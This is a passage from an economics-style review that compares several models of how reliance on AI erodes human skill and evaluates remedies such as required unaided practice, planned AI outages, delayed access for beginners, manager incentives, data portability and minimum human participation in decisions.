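The trap also depends on slow relearning. If half of the lost skill came back in six months, the buyer would return to unaided work even with no skill left, because doing so would be worth 9.33. Competition can keep the later price low, but the buyer would then stay dependent on the assistant. All the numbers in this example are new calculations.

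### Is one day a week enough practice?

A rule could require people to do some of their work without AI. Park and colleagues report that doing 20% of tasks unaided, which they compare to one AI-free day in a five-day week, preserves 92% more capability. That is a relative increase, with average skill rising from 0.159 to 0.305, so people still lose most of what they could do.

The other models predict lower long-run skill if people delegate the remaining 80%. Caosun and Aral's equation gives 20% of the maximum. Huang and Vishnoi's gives 11% with their default decay strength of f = 2, and Park and colleagues' own equation gives less than 1% at the rates they use in their simulation.

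The gap appears to arise mainly because the 20% figure leaves out some of the practice people get. Park and colleagues assume that AI covers 70% of tasks and is unavailable 5% of the time. If people always do the other 30% of tasks themselves, a rule that removes a fifth of the remaining delegation leaves the AI with 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 53%, of their work, and they do 47% themselves. The next table compares the models when people do equal amounts of unaided work.

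| Work done unaided | Skill, Caosun and Aral | Skill, Huang and Vishnoi | Skill, Park and colleagues' equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 11% | Under 1% |
| 47% | 47% | 31% | 34% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 85% |

At 47%, the models roughly agree with one another and with the simulated 30.5%. To keep half of their skill, people must do 50% of their work unaided in the first model, 67% in the second and 54% in the third. A rule of one unaided day in five is far too weak in all three if people delegate everything on the other four days.

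A 20% rule would have no effect on Caosun and Aral's informed buyer, who already does 87.5% of the work. It would affect people who would otherwise delegate everything, like the worker in the customer service example. That worker's total output would fall from 12.00 to 11.84, and their long-run skill would be 0.2 instead of zero. Park and colleagues put the productivity loss on practice days at about 20%, but this figure is an assumption because their model doesn't include output.

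Huang and Vishnoi's model supports a stricter rule that can be temporary. If the AI's skill is 0.5 and people must do more than two-thirds of their work unaided, they eventually become more skilled than the AI and choose to delegate less, so the rule can end. If the AI's skill is 0.8, they must do more than 89% unaided, which is close to a ban. In this model, light practice leaves people dependent on the AI, however long they keep it up.

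All three models may understate how much a little practice can help, since they treat an hour of routine work and an hour of well-designed training as the same. The best-known precedent for such practice is in aviation. According to Park and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends, but does not require, that pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low. They report no results from this advice. It may also train the wrong skill, since the airline pilots tested in a simulator had more trouble tracking their position than flying by hand. By the same reasoning, a purchasing department should have its buyers practise judging suppliers more than filling in forms.

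### Switching the AI off on purpose

Park and colleagues also find that people keep more skill if the AI sometimes fails. With an AI capability of 0.9, average skill is 0.127 if the AI never fails, 0.278 if it is unavailable 20% of the time, and 0.346 at 25%. They call this antifragility and recommend something like fire drills. Failures work the same way as required practice, except that people can't choose when to practise.

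Bad timing can be expensive. Suppose the AI gets 90% of tasks right, and people working alone get a share right that equals their skill. Without outages, 90% of the work is correct. If the AI is off a quarter of the time, only about 76% is correct. In exchange, people could do 35% of the work properly if the AI disappeared, instead of 13%. Judged by correct work alone, and ignoring relearning, the drills pay only if the chance of being without the AI later is about 39% or more. (The comparison is a new calculation.)

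A firm can get most of the practice without the mistakes by running drills on old cases where it already knows the right answer. Buyers could compare last year's quotes without AI, then see how the chosen suppliers performed. This takes staff time but puts no orders at risk. It would also help organisations follow Moon and Boudreaux's recommendation to test whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to.

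### Protecting beginners

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people who are slower to change how much they delegate can escape dependence, but only if they start out worse than the AI. Being slow gives them more time to learn before delegation takes over. It hinders people who are already better than the AI, because they need to cut back quickly.

Huang and Vishnoi propose a more selective version, in which people cut back faster when their own work beats the AI's and otherwise behave as before. New calculations show how far both changes move the tipping share, for an AI with a skill of 0.5:

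| Starting skill | Default | A third of the speed | Twice as fast when cutting back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 7% | 18% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 47% | 76% |

Advising people to stop using AI when they can do better themselves helps experts but does nothing for beginners. Beginners are the most at risk, but they have not yet produced any evidence that they can do better than the AI.

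Adding a fee or a tedious extra step to delegation helps both groups by making the AI look worse. Adding 0.21 to the perceived error of an AI with a skill of 0.8 makes it as tempting as one with a skill of 0.5. The tipping share for someone with a skill of 0.3 then rises from about 1% to 15%. Undoing dependence takes a much larger deterrent than preventing it in this model, since a person who has already lost nearly all their skill would return only if about 0.96 were added to the AI's perceived error.

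The most direct protection is to give people AI only after they have learned the basics, which Caosun and Aral recommend for training programmes such as medical residencies and engineering apprenticeships. As AI improves, people need a longer period of unaided work first. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a beginner with a skill of 0.2 needs 2.1 time units of unaided work to match an AI with a skill of 0.5, and 6.5 to match one with a skill of 0.8. Few firms will want to pay a junior to work slowly for three times as long, particularly if the junior may then leave.

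Schools can impose a delay more easily, because pupils aren't there to produce anything. China's Ministry of Education told schools in 2025 that primary pupils should not use open-ended AI tools on their own. There is more evidence on phone restrictions. At least 37 American states and Washington, D.C. restricted phones in schools by May 2026, and Allcott and colleagues cite several studies in which such rules improved pupils' well-being or results. But a phone ban works partly by removing a distraction during lessons, whereas pupils delegate much of their schoolwork at home.

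Another option is to punish detected AI use, which Huang and Vishnoi treat as a heavier penalty for errors in AI work. If a teacher catches half of the AI work, an AI with a skill of 0.8 becomes about as attractive as one with a skill of 0.65. Their calculation leaves out pupils the teacher wrongly accuses.

Parents and schools may also be reluctant to act because others don't. The American campaign Wait Until 8th asks parents to pledge to delay giving their children smartphones, and the pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same year at the same school have signed. Firms that want to keep junior staff practising their skills could make a similar pact, so that none has to go first. Competition authorities might object if the pact raised prices.

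### Tools that make people think

An assistant can ask for some of the thinking before it helps. Caosun and Aral list four ways of doing this:

- A junior lawyer drafts an analysis before seeing the AI's.
- A diagnostic tool shows the doctor its reasoning along with several possible diagnoses.
- A system handles routine scans and sends unclear ones to a radiologist.
- A consultant uses AI for background research and then reworks the argument for the client.

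All four make the result depend more on the person's judgement, which raises b, and three of them lower A, the part of the AI's value that doesn't depend on the user.

A higher b makes workers better off in the model but doesn't necessarily protect their skill. A worker with A = 1 and b = 1 produced a total output of 10.16 and finished with a skill of 0.875. With A = 0.8 and b = 1.3, output was higher, at 10.25, but final skill was slightly lower, at 0.86. Workers have more reason to use a tool that rewards expertise, and the model counts every use as lost practice. Coaching preserves skill only if people practise while they use the tool, which the model assumes they don't do.

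The experiment with Turkish high-school students suggests that assistants can be designed to avoid harming learning, since a chatbot that gave hints did not lower exam grades. Chalkidis and Søgaard tried a simpler approach. They instructed the model DeepSeek V3.2 to ask users questions and leave some steps to them, and it did so in three short examples. They did not test whether anybody learned more, and they acknowledge that developers have little commercial reason to make assistants more demanding.

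Users may not want such an assistant either. A tired buyer who has to answer three questions before getting a recommendation can open a rival's app instead. But an employer or a school can require the demanding version, and people with enough foresight might choose it, much as some limit their own phone use.

### Longer horizons for managers

When a manager decides how much staff delegate to AI, limits on the staff's own behaviour do not address the problem. Caosun and Aral suggest tying managers' bonuses to how their workers' skills develop over several years, with payments that vest late or that the firm can take back.

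A new calculation shows how large the incentive would have to be. It assumes that a manager who expects to stay three years (r = 0.33) decides for the buyer, with A = b = 1. The manager would delegate 26% of the work, while the buyer would choose 12.5%. To choose 12.5%, the manager would need a yearly bonus worth 0.575 for each unit of the buyer's skill, more than half of what a fully skilled person produces. Output would start 7% lower with the bonus than without it, but in the long run it would be 0.98 instead of 0.93.

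Tying managers' bonuses to their workers' long-term skill is one of the better-targeted ideas, because it changes the incentives of the person who decides how AI is used. However, the firm has to measure skill fairly, and managers may train workers for the test. Shareholders who plan to sell soon may also prefer the plan the manager would have chosen without the new bonus. Caosun and Aral propose an experiment that would give some managers short-term bonuses and others multi-year ones, then compare AI use and skill between the two groups.

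### Easier switching

Rules that let people take their data elsewhere would reduce dependence on a single provider. The European Union has given people this right since 2018 for personal data they have provided to a company. The right is less useful for what an assistant has inferred about them, which may be the hardest part to rebuild.

A right to move data doesn't include a right to let a new assistant use one's accounts, and Zhang and Xu treat the second right separately. Giving platforms a veto discourages investment in agents, but if users can bring in any agent, developers invest too little in safety because other people bear some of the risk. Zhang and Xu favour requiring platforms to admit agents that meet certain conditions and letting them refuse the rest. For example, users would have to authorise the agent and be able to revoke its access, and auditors would have to be able to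 check what it did. Someone would have to certify the agents, and certification could keep out small developers.

These rules make AI cheaper and more useful, so they are likely to increase total delegation. In the earlier example, a price cut of 0.1 raised delegation from 12.5% to 17.5%. A tax of 0.1 would cancel that increase while leaving buyers free to switch, and the government would collect money that previously went to the provider. Without a tax, easier switching protects people from a bad provider but does not preserve their ability to work without AI.

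### Keeping people in the decision

None of the measures so far guarantees that people keep power over collective decisions. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure.

In the earlier purchasing committee, three AI systems could outvote two people. Suppose a new rule requires every winning majority to include at least one person. The AI systems can no longer decide alone, and nine minimal winning coalitions remain, each with one or two people in it. The rule gives the two people a joint veto, but they still can't approve a supplier without an AI vote. If they have lost the skill to judge suppliers, they may not use the veto, so the rule works best when they also practise judging suppliers.

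Requiring human approval delays decisions, and this disadvantage is greatest where rivals don't accept the same rule. A country that required human approval of every military decision would want its opponents to do the same.

| Intervention | Problem it addresses | Support from the models | Real-world evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests without AI | People don't know how much skill they have lost | Indirect, since informed people may still delegate | No trial of its effect on delegation |
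| Tax on delegation | Harm to other people | Strong if someone can measure the harm | None for AI, but higher prices reduce smoking |
| Payment for contributing knowledge | Loss of shared knowledge | Strong, and better than limiting accuracy | None for AI |
| Limits on the accuracy of advice | Loss of shared knowledge | Works in one model, at a high cost to users | None |
| Self-set limits | Weak self-control | Strong for people who foresee the problem | Cut social media use by 16% in a randomised experiment |
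| Mandatory breaks and reminders | Overuse of AI companions | Weak for skill loss | In force in China since July 2026, too early for results |
| Commitment to later prices | Free trials that create dependence | Strong where skills return slowly | None for AI |
| Required practice | Skill loss | Weak at 20% of work, stronger above half | Regulators advise pilots to fly by hand, with no results reported |
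| Planned outages | Skill loss and untested backups | Similar to practice, with more mistakes | None for AI |
| Later access for beginners | Never learning the skill | Strong, but costlier as AI improves | Indirect, from school phone rules |
| Slower changes in reliance | Early dependence | Helps beginners and harms experts | None |
| Tools that coach | Lost practice | Mixed | Hints avoided the fall in exam grades among Turkish students |
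| Longer horizons for managers | Managers who ignore workers' losses | Strong | None for AI |
| Data portability and agent access | Dependence on one provider | Strong for that problem, but may raise total delegation | An EU right to move data since 2018, with no known effect on AI delegation |
| Minimum human participation | Loss of collective control | Preserves a veto, though not the skill to use it | None for AI |
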